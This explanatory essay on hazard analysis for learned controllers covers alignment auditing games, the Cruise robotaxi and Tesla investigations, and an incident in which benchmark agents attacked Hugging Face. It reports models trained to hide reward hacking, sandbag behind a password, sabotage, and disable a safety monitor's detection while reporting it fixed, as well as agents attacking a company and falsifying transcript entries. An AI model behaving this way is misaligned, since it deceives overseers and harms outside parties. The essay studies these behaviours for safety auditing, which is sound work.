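An analyst usually can't check a surrogate model, an attribution graph or an agent's explanation against the true rule, because nobody knows it. She can test an account's predictions, but a wrong account may predict correctly in every case she thinks of, as "get the coin" did on CoinRun's training levels. To score a method against a known answer, researchers train a rule into a network and ask others to find it. The experiment in which GPT-4o reported its own decision weights used a planted rule to test self-report. In an auditing game, auditors investigate a network without knowing what the trainers planted, and can use several methods.

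### An assistant that exploits its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training. To do this, they invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One, described in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, is a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish.

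The model first learned about the biases from invented documents. Further training taught it to exploit them and to hide that it was doing so. Under one of the invented biases, reward models gave very low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective also served it.

The trainers have to check that the model learned the rule they meant to plant. Marks and colleagues did this by leaving a few biases out of the later training. The model had read about these biases but had never been rewarded for exploiting them, so if it exploited them anyway, that would be evidence that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the same check on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model exploited the omitted biases when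 it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but it generalised less well when it was trained only to imitate the better answers.

Four teams investigated the original model. The three that had its weights and samples of its training data all found the planted objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it despite extensive efforts. Marks says such audits take a team a few days.

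The three successful teams had the data as well as the weights, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two, though the result is often taken as support for looking inside models. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access.

Researchers exposed the objective through both the model's internal activity and its text. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that were active when the model was processing its objective, even on innocuous questions. The text revealed the objective when they had the model write the user's next message, because it had been trained to keep the objective secret only in its role as the assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this method produced information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, while having the model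 continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Even the lower rate is useful if an auditor can easily take many samples, since about 250 give a 95% chance of at least one disclosure, though the auditor still has to recognise it.

### Repeating the game

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to do the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, tested an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick with its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

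Anthropic reports that interpretability and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may not be representative. A second agent, designed to hold hundreds of probing conversations, found 7 of the 10 behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

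Self-report gave a different result in the Llama replication. After being trained to resist questioning, the model hardly ever revealed its objective, whether it was writing as the user or describing the assistant in the third person. The planted objective was the same as in the original, but the base model and the concealment training were different. An analyst therefore can't assume that questions that work on one model will work on another, even when both have the same objective.

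Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several biases, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films. It was also active on the documents about the biases, which suggests that the model had connected the biases to one another. In the original Llama, however, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry. The researchers already knew the answer when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

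### Comparing tools on the same models

The broadest comparison uses *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 Llama models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour by training some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it.

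They also trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method had models imitate evasive answers, while the stronger one also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each test, it could chat with the audited model and use at most one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was correct. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

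| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
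| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no interpretability, but they need more control over the model's input than some suppliers allow. The five tools that used internal activity helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They raised average success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession.

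These categories don't correspond exactly to behavioural testing, interpretability and self-report. An agent in an ordinary chat can both observe a model's behaviour and ask the model about it. Forcing a reply to begin with an admission elicits a self-report, while having the model continue raw text may reproduce what it read in training. The honesty tool changes the model's internal activity to get a better self-report.

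One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs, and adding features from a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. It succeeded in 15 with forced openings and a helper, and also in 15 with raw text and a helper. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to illustrate how tools can help, so the gains are larger than usual.

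None of the internal tools helped the agent with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had the model write user messages, the simulated users claimed to work at Anthropic, and this gave the agent an idea for a test it hadn't thought of. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the milder training against confession.

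Before any training against confession, the models trained on documents often described their planted behaviour when asked, but most of those trained on conversations didn't do so reliably. The conversation-trained models are closer to an ordinary learned controller, which learns from examples or rewards rather than from descriptions of its own behaviour.

### When a useful tool doesn't help the auditor

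Some tools found good evidence, but the agent didn't use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the answers the tests expected without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found directly relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for the cheating.

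Another model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier test conversations described this directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy. Across the four versions of each behaviour, the summaries raised detection of undue deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but reduced detection of a strong concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

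A simpler problem was that agents didn't use the tools much. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text, they never tried it. The helper model solved this by writing up to 100 varied prompts at once. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. That is plausible, since Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and had a limited budget for each investigation. But human analysts can also misread such summaries, and can infer the wrong loss scenario from an accurate feature label or transcript.

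### When some of the models are harmless

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent wasn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor finds a real problem, but not how often it reports one that doesn't exist. This matters because the honesty tool often made models admit to misbehaviour that they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

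*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models to measure such errors. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

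It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and misclassifying all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Conversations and test results were misleading because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model, and the harmless models' odd behavior looked suspicious. Probes for deception identified one sandbagger on many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them.

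In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

The auditor did much better in a game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to evade an audit, and added two harmless versions. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent. He classified all five correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

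Coin flips would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time, so the count alone is fairly good evidence. The transcripts strengthen it, because in some of them the models had written that they intended sabotage. However, the agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring ones. Averaging over conversations is a particularly poor way to report results for hazard analysis, where one rare action can cause a loss.

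Another way to include a harmless model is to pair it with a compromised one. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two nearly identical models, only one of which had been trained on harmful behaviour. This controls for oddities that both models share, but it also tells the auditors that one of the two is compromised, whereas an analyst with a single brake controller doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

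### Whether planted rules resemble learned ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Trainers add them to a finished model in a short, narrow round of training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training alters a small, readable part of the model's internal activity. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that uses this by comparing a model's weights before and after the added training. An analyst could try the same with two versions of a supplier's model, but a brake controller trained from random weights has no earlier, well-behaved version to compare it with.

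Training on documents also helps the auditor. Raw text completion, used with a helper, found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. It helped much less with models trained on conversations. The tool may work largely by recovering the training documents, which wouldn't exist for a rule that arose in ordinary training.

The training against confession has the opposite effect. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the tools' average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. These figures may be too pessimistic for a network that only outputs brake commands, because it has no such training and can't give evasive answers. The figures are more relevant to language-model agents, especially if ordinary training has rewarded those agents for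 presenting themselves well.

The designers acknowledge most of this. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best represents the difficulty of auditing future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training in sandbagging leaves no reasoning for a monitor to read. Real sandbaggers that reason about their strategy might be easier to catch, or harder if they adapt to the investigation. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the study, they add that their sandbaggers were probably too similar to harmless models that hadn't been prompted to do their best. Treutlein and colleagues call for tests with subtler sabotage, concealment and models that recognise an audit.

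Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors search for a hidden goal and fail to find one, "that will provide some assurance". How much depends on two rates. If *d* is the chance that an audit detects a real problem and *f* is the chance that it reports one in a harmless model, an audit that finds nothing changes the odds of a problem as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

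If the analyst starts with a 10% suspicion and the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean audit reduces her suspicion to about 1.5% at a detection rate of 86.6%, but only to about 8% at a rate of 22.2%. Both figures are optimistic, because the agents had ten guesses and the false-alarm rate *f* is unlikely to be zero.

### What the scores say about a control algorithm

An auditor in these games has to find one unusual trait, whereas a hazard analyst needs to know how the controller will act in many situations. AuditBench gives full credit for recognising that a model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. That finding predicts a tendency, but the auditor doesn't have to say which questions will trigger it or what the model will answer. The scores therefore measure only part of what an STPA analyst needs to predict actions in untested contexts.

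Testing for a known behaviour seems easier than discovering it. Another of Anthropic's agents received a description of a behaviour and built tests for it. In 88% of runs, the tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't, and the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. This is encouraging for STPA, because its unsafe control actions, such as "the agent deletes a file that a program is using", already describe what to look for.

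None of the games tested whether auditors could distinguish a wrong process model from a bad rule. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, a model has to repair a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory. The model disables the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reports the problem fixed. The trainers had planted a rule of sabotage, which probably explains the edit. But a harmless model might make the same edit if its process model wrongly included detection patterns filling the memory. When the researchers used another model to look for subtle flaws that could indicate sabotage, it found some in the harmless models' work too.

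In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagger, even though the blue team couldn't reliably tell which models needed it. The demonstration had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming, so an engineer would still need to know which task that was, or apply the training to every task that mattered. Harmless models sometimes improved as well, so improvement didn't reliably identify a sandbagger, but this is no reason to avoid the remedy.

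A game designed for STPA could plant the same unsafe action in two controllers, with a different cause in each. Two brake networks might both fail to brake after landing, one because it misreads a locked wheel as a stopped aircraft, and the other because it has learned not to brake in a crosswind, even though it registers the motion correctly. Auditors would have to predict each network's command in landings they hadn't seen, say whether correcting its process model would restore braking, and choose a change that restored braking on landing without causing it during takeoff. Including a third, harmless network would make it possible to measure how often auditors report a fault that isn't there.

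## What investigators recovered after real incidents

After a real accident, investigators have to work out the rule the system followed from whatever it recorded, whereas experimenters in an auditing game already know the rule and invent the situation. Investigators have reconstructed the rule for a robotaxi built from separate modules and for a group of language-model agents. The US road-safety regulator is now attempting the same for cars driven by a neural network.

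### A robotaxi that moved off with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its published report includes a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines scattered through the two documents. The investigators had camera images, speeds, the commands the software sent, and the software's record of what it had detected and predicted.

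| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the neighbouring car are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The neighbouring car hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
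| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering because something is occupying the road |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The pull-over was a planned manoeuvre to bring the car to a stable stop after a problem. The investigators found that the car pulled over because its software had misclassified the collision. The collision detector relied on object tracking from just before the impact, when the car's body was blocking much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian. A map error also helped to trigger the pull-over. The car stopped early because the software treated a slipping wheel as a fault in the car's motion. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

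An STPA analyst can use this account with little change. The unsafe control action is moving off while a person is under the car. The process model contained "side impact", so the control algorithm pulled the car over. If the process model had contained "person under the car", the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

Koopman argues that the rule was inadequate too. The car had braked because its software treated the unidentified object as a possible person, but the software didn't take that into account when choosing whether to move again. In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he describes this as the car forgetting that it had just run over a presumed pedestrian. Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before it moved again. A rule requiring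 the car to wait for them after hitting a possible person would have prevented the dragging, even with the wrong classification.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the components may all have worked as designed.

The timeline explains less about the learned parts of the system. A machine-learning model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, but the timeline doesn't show what the model based this on. It also doesn't explain why the tracking software lost her when she was a few feet away and still visible to its sensors. After the collision, a side camera had her legs in view throughout, and the software detected them briefly but didn't classify them. Engineers could write the waiting rule without answering these questions because they knew which module's output had led to the pull-over.

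### What the regulator asked Tesla

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver must supervise. Tesla said that version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced most of the hand-written driving code for city streets with a single "end-to-end" network, trained on video to turn camera images into driving commands.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has two investigations relevant to how this system selects driving actions. One, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, opened in October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million vehicles. By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and 4 media reports. The alleged violations included driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes.

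NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to provide a timeline for every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how the system perceived and classified the traffic signal, whether it was right, whether it conflicted with the map, and, separately, what driving response the system planned. The agency also asked for the system's theory of operation, relevant tests and simulations, design changes and the reasons for them, and Tesla's view of the causes and failure mechanisms.

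These questions divide the problem much as STPA does. If a car runs a red light, the process model was wrong if the car had classified the light as green, and the rule was wrong if it had classified the light as red and planned to go anyway. This reasoning only works if the driving commands depend on the recorded classification, and in an end-to-end network they may not. The network could compute one output that labels traffic lights for the driver's display and, separately, another that controls the car. A log entry of "red" could then be accurate even if the classification didn't affect the driving, just as a probe can accurately read a variable that the network doesn't use.

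The letter doesn't mention a neural network, but NHTSA does ask about conflicts between what the system indicates to the driver and what it plans to do. Such a conflict would be useful evidence that the display no longer matched the driving, but it wouldn't show what the driving depended on.

Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026, and its contents don't appear to be public. The company can ask the agency to keep business secrets confidential if it also supplies a redacted version. So the questions show what the regulator considers necessary for an explanation, but not whether Tesla can provide one.

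The other investigation concerns crashes in poor visibility. One crash killed a 71-year-old woman in Rimrock, Arizona, who had got out of a vehicle after an earlier collision. According to World Auto Forum's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*, the agency wanted to know whether FSD detects poor visibility and responds properly, and whether it gives drivers enough information to decide when to take over. Smart Cities Dive reported that in May 2025 the agency also asked how Tesla planned to evaluate its driving technology on public roads.

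NHTSA upgraded its investigation of low-visibility crashes involving Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and sent Tesla a 24-part request on 2 July. By then the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal, according to Internet Info Agency's *U.S. Regulators Probe Tesla FSD in Low-Visibility Crash, May Impose $139M Fine* (2026). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the agency wants an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and connects the demand with Tesla's decision to remove radar from its cars. The investigation was still open in late July 2026.

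The radar question is promising because the agency can pursue it without understanding the network. In the *STPA Handbook*'s terms, it concerns feedback that the design doesn't include. If radar would have detected an obstacle that the cameras missed in fog or glare, no rule could have used that information, because the car never received it. To establish this in a particular crash, investigators would have to show that the cameras missed the obstacle, because a network can also fail to respond to something plainly visible in its images.

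### The same crash without modules

If a single network had driven the Cruise car, the recordings would show the same video, speeds and pull-over, but might have no entry for the type of collision. Investigators would know that the car had moved off with a person underneath, but not whether the network had computed something equivalent to "side impact" or had detected the person and moved the car anyway.

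In the modular car, the logged entry "side impact" can be treated as a cause of the manoeuvre because engineers wrote the code that links the two. In the end-to-end car, investigators would have to establish that link by experiment. They could replay the recorded images through the network with the pedestrian's legs made more conspicuous, and check whether its output would have kept the car still. They could also train a probe to detect "person under the car" in the network's activity, then edit that activity to see whether the output changed. Both experiments require the exact version of the network that was driving, and training the probe requires examples of a person under the car, which almost never happens.

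| Question | Modular car | End-to-end car |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | Speeds, commands and video | The same |
| What did it take the situation to be? | Recorded outputs of each module | Recorded labels, if any, which may not affect the driving |
| Why did that lead to the action? | Written code between modules | Replay, interventions on the network, or inference |
| What can engineers change? | One rule or one module | Training, sensors, or a check outside the network |

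The modular design makes the investigation easier, but by less than these two cases suggest. Cruise published a finished analysis when it was trying to regain its licence to operate, while the Tesla investigations are still running and much of the evidence may be confidential. Tesla may know far more about its network's failures than outsiders do. Engineers can also build a network that computes its driving commands entirely from intermediate outputs, which would give it part of the modular car's advantage.

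### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Language-model agents write out their reasoning, which gives investigators a kind of evidence that neither car could provide. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder, citing OpenAI, reported at the time that the agents did this to steal solutions to the benchmark.

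Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board that about 1,200 agents had used to communicate, along with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

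Each task required an agent to obtain a secret string by a specified method. Within hours, agents on the board had found another way to work out the correct strings, so they had little need to steal them. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had used a different method. Many had also concluded that their own tasks were impossible by the permitted method, and the benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. These agents still lacked information about how the scorer checked an answer.

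The other part comes from what the agents wrote. METR had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and an attacker could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
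| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have given both reasons, so the first two counts hardly distinguish the explanations. The preference for the scorer explanation depends on a further judgement of each agent's primary motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. If 15 agents were mislabelled, the two motives could be equally common. METR thinks the labels may instead undercount the scorer motive, because an agent could want records of other attempts to learn how they had been scored. What the agents already had is stronger evidence than the labels, and the two together make the scorer explanation convincing.

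The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked their methods. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. In STPA terms, their process model was flawed, and a correct one would probably have removed the main reason for the attack.

Better information about scoring would have corrected the agents' belief, but it would not have removed their willingness to attack. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in, though at least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. An agent with a different impossible task could reason in the same way about another target.

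### How sure METR is

METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. METR didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The investigators also didn't have time to check the labels for the 100 agents carefully.

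The records also have gaps. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts contain entries the agents falsified, apparently as small tests, and METR can't rule out subtler changes. Even an intact chain of thought may omit what influenced an action.

Investigators usually check an agent's stated reason by changing it and running the agent again. METR couldn't do that for the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. Nobody could tell a copy of the model that the scorer ignored methods and see whether it still attacked. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, although an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases. METR also doesn't know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at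 the same moment on 12 July, so it can't say how they would have used what they found.

### One sequence, known after the loss

An incident can reveal a scenario that nobody would have tested. Cruise employees described tracking a pedestrian in such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", yet such a collision happened on an ordinary street. The attack on Hugging Face depended on hundreds of supposedly isolated agents finding one another, which a test of a single agent can't reproduce. One such event can refute a claim that a controller always waits after a collision, or that it stays within its assigned task. Incidents also show real consequences, including how operators and managers respond, which a simulation usually leaves out.

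But it is only one path, and the Cruise records don't show what the car would have done if its lidar had had a clear view or if the person had fallen to one side. The 700 attacking agents were mostly copies of one model and were reading one another's messages, so they are closer to one event with many participants than to 700 independent trials. They were also working on a benchmark and expected a score, so their actions are weak evidence about agents doing ordinary work.

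Hindsight affects which causes investigators choose, because people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An investigator who knows about the crash sees the conflict between the two predicted paths 4.8 seconds before impact as an obvious warning, without counting the times similar paths crossed harmlessly. A software rule that braked for every such conflict might cause rear-end collisions.

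Some judgements are less affected by knowing the outcome. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian entirely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. That calculation depends on speed, distance and braking delay, so it would still be true if nobody had been hurt. Whether the car *should* have reacted in that time depends on the standard of comparison. Koopman complains that Exponent kept changing the standard, at one point comparing the car with a human driver who couldn't have reacted so fast, and at others excusing the car as an immature robot.

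Quinn Emanuel correctly stated that the accident wouldn't have happened but for the driver who hit the pedestrian first. By the same test, the Cruise car's late braking was a cause of its collision with her, and the pull-over was a cause of the dragging. Which cause to focus on depends on the investigation's purpose. A court may care most about the driver who fled, while a hazard analyst needs the causes that engineers can change.

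Hindsight can also make motives look clearer than they were. METR notes that agents often joined the attack on Hugging Face with no clear idea how it would help them, only a vague hope of finding something interesting. An analysis agent that has to label the reason for joining will usually give a definite one, even when the agent had only that vague hope.

Investigators depend on the developer for nearly everything. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the later published reports present the company as favourably as possible. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR says that, apart from what it notes, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also says that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected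 some of its drafting decisions.

OpenAI's first sets of transcripts, about 285 in all, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. When METR traced 15 messages about the attack, it could find the author of only three in those transcripts. At METR's request, OpenAI then supplied a broader set, which METR estimates covered the authors of well over 95% of the board's messages. Without tracing those messages, the investigators could have mistaken a minority of the activity for all of it.

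An analyst can reduce this dependence before an incident by making record-keeping a safety requirement. For an end-to-end controller, the developer would have to keep the inputs and the exact weights of every version in service, and let outside investigators rerun the controller with them. Investigators could then test a proposed cause by experiment, which METR could not do.

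## One analysis using all three sources: an autobrake run by a neural network

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the software in the *STPA Handbook*'s autobrake with a trained neural network. The numbers in this example are invented unless they come from a named source, but the scenario is plausible. *A Data-Driven Slip Estimation Approach for Effective Braking Control* (2022) describes a network that detects runway condition and estimates how much wheel slip gives efficient braking, while a conventional controller applies the brakes. In one simulated landing on a surface that changed twice, the aircraft stopped in 640 metres with the network and 1,338 metres with another estimator.

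The hypothetical network has a larger role. It receives the wheel speeds, the signals from the touchdown switches on the landing gear, the aircraft's acceleration and the engine thrust setting, and outputs the brake command itself. The unsafe control action is the familiar one, that the autobrake is armed and gives no brake command during the landing roll. The analysts consider three causes:

- the network represents the aircraft as stopped;
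- the network represents the aircraft as airborne;
- the network correctly represents the aircraft as rolling on the ground, and still doesn't brake.

The first two are flaws in the process model, and the last is a flaw in the control algorithm.

### Finding when the command goes missing

The engineers begin with a simulator, where they can vary the wheel speed and touchdown signals separately. They draw the combinations they test from the Handbook's loss scenarios, such as a locked wheel on a moving aircraft or a touchdown switch that closes late.

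If the command disappears when wheel speed reads zero and the touchdown switches work normally, the network may represent the aircraft as stopped. If it disappears when the switches stay open and the wheels turn normally, the network may represent the aircraft as airborne. If it disappears in strong crosswinds even though both signals are correct, the engineers have reason to suspect the rule.

A simulated wet runway alone wouldn't distinguish these cases. Hydroplaning wheels turn slowly, but so do the wheels of an aircraft that has almost stopped and wheels that haven't yet spun up after touchdown.

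In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used a similar procedure on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. Its network estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image, and a hand-written controller steers it along the runway's centreline. The aircraft got within 1.5 metres of the line and stayed there in only 55% of about 4,000 simulated runs. Performance was erratic on clear afternoons, so the researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

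They then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft passed every time, so the estimates had caused the failures, not the steering rule. The autobrake's engineers can copy the shadow experiment but not this substitution, because their network goes straight from signals to a brake command. If the network stops braking at zero wheel speed, it might represent the aircraft as stopped, or it might represent the aircraft as rolling and have a learned rule that connects zero wheel speed directly to no braking.

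### Separating a wrong state from a bad rule

The engineers therefore have to make the substitution inside the network. They train a probe on the network's internal activity to classify each moment of a landing as "airborne", "rolling" or "stopped". Wheel speed nearly always reads zero when an aircraft has stopped, so a probe could score well by using wheel speed alone. It would output "stopped" whenever a wheel locked, whatever the network represented.

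Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, dealt with a similar problem in the language model BERT. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb agrees with "boy", but "keys" is closer to it. They used one set of probes to edit the model's activity and another to check the edits. They trained the checking probes on different sentences, selected so that whether one noun was singular or plural didn't predict whether the other was. The autobrake's engineers could balance their simulated landings in the same way, by including many locked wheels on moving aircraft and some false speed readings on stopped ones.

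They then overwrite "stopped" with "rolling" in a landing where the brake command is missing. If the command appears, the process model was probably at fault.

Canby and colleagues judged such edits by how completely they changed the intended variable and how little they affected others. They found a trade-off between the two, and no method was reliable in every layer. Replacing a value worked better than erasing it, so the engineers should replace "stopped" with "rolling" instead of just deleting it.

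An incomplete edit can make a process-model flaw look like a bad rule. An edit that also changes other variables can trigger the brakes directly, which makes a bad rule look like a process-model flaw. The engineers can check for these unintended changes by making the same edit during a simulated takeoff, when the aircraft is also rolling but the edit should not produce a brake command.

If the probe reads "rolling" and the network still doesn't brake, that is evidence against the rule only if the network uses the activity the probe reads. The engineers can test this by changing that activity to represent "stopped" during a normal landing. If the network keeps braking, either the edit failed or the brake command doesn't depend on that activity.

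The engineers also need to know how a wrong state arose. According to Thomas, the controller may start with a wrong default, update the state late, or stop updating it too soon. The probe's output over the course of a landing can help identify the cause. If "stopped" appears whenever a wheel locks, the network is misinterpreting a correct sensor reading. If "airborne" continues after touchdown, the network has failed to update the state.

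*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a simpler use of a network's internal activity. Its rules flag invalid outputs from TaxiNet, an aircraft network, based on the activity of neurons in three of its layers, but they don't identify why an output is invalid.

The braking network can't contribute a self-report, because a brake command is its only output.

### Why most of the probe's alarms would be false

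The manufacturer might want to run the probe on every landing and warn the pilots when it detects a false "stopped" state. Suppose this state occurs in 1 landing in 1,000. The probe detects 95% of the false states (its sensitivity) and gives no warning on 95% of the other landings (its specificity).

| In 100,000 landings | False state present | False state absent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of landings | 100 | 99,900 |
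| Alarms | 95 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are true. Casscells and colleagues gave physicians a similar problem about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* discusses it as a classic case of people neglecting the base rate, which is how common the condition is.

The calculation also assumes one reading per landing. If the probe took 20 independent readings, about 64% of landings without the false state would set off at least one alarm.

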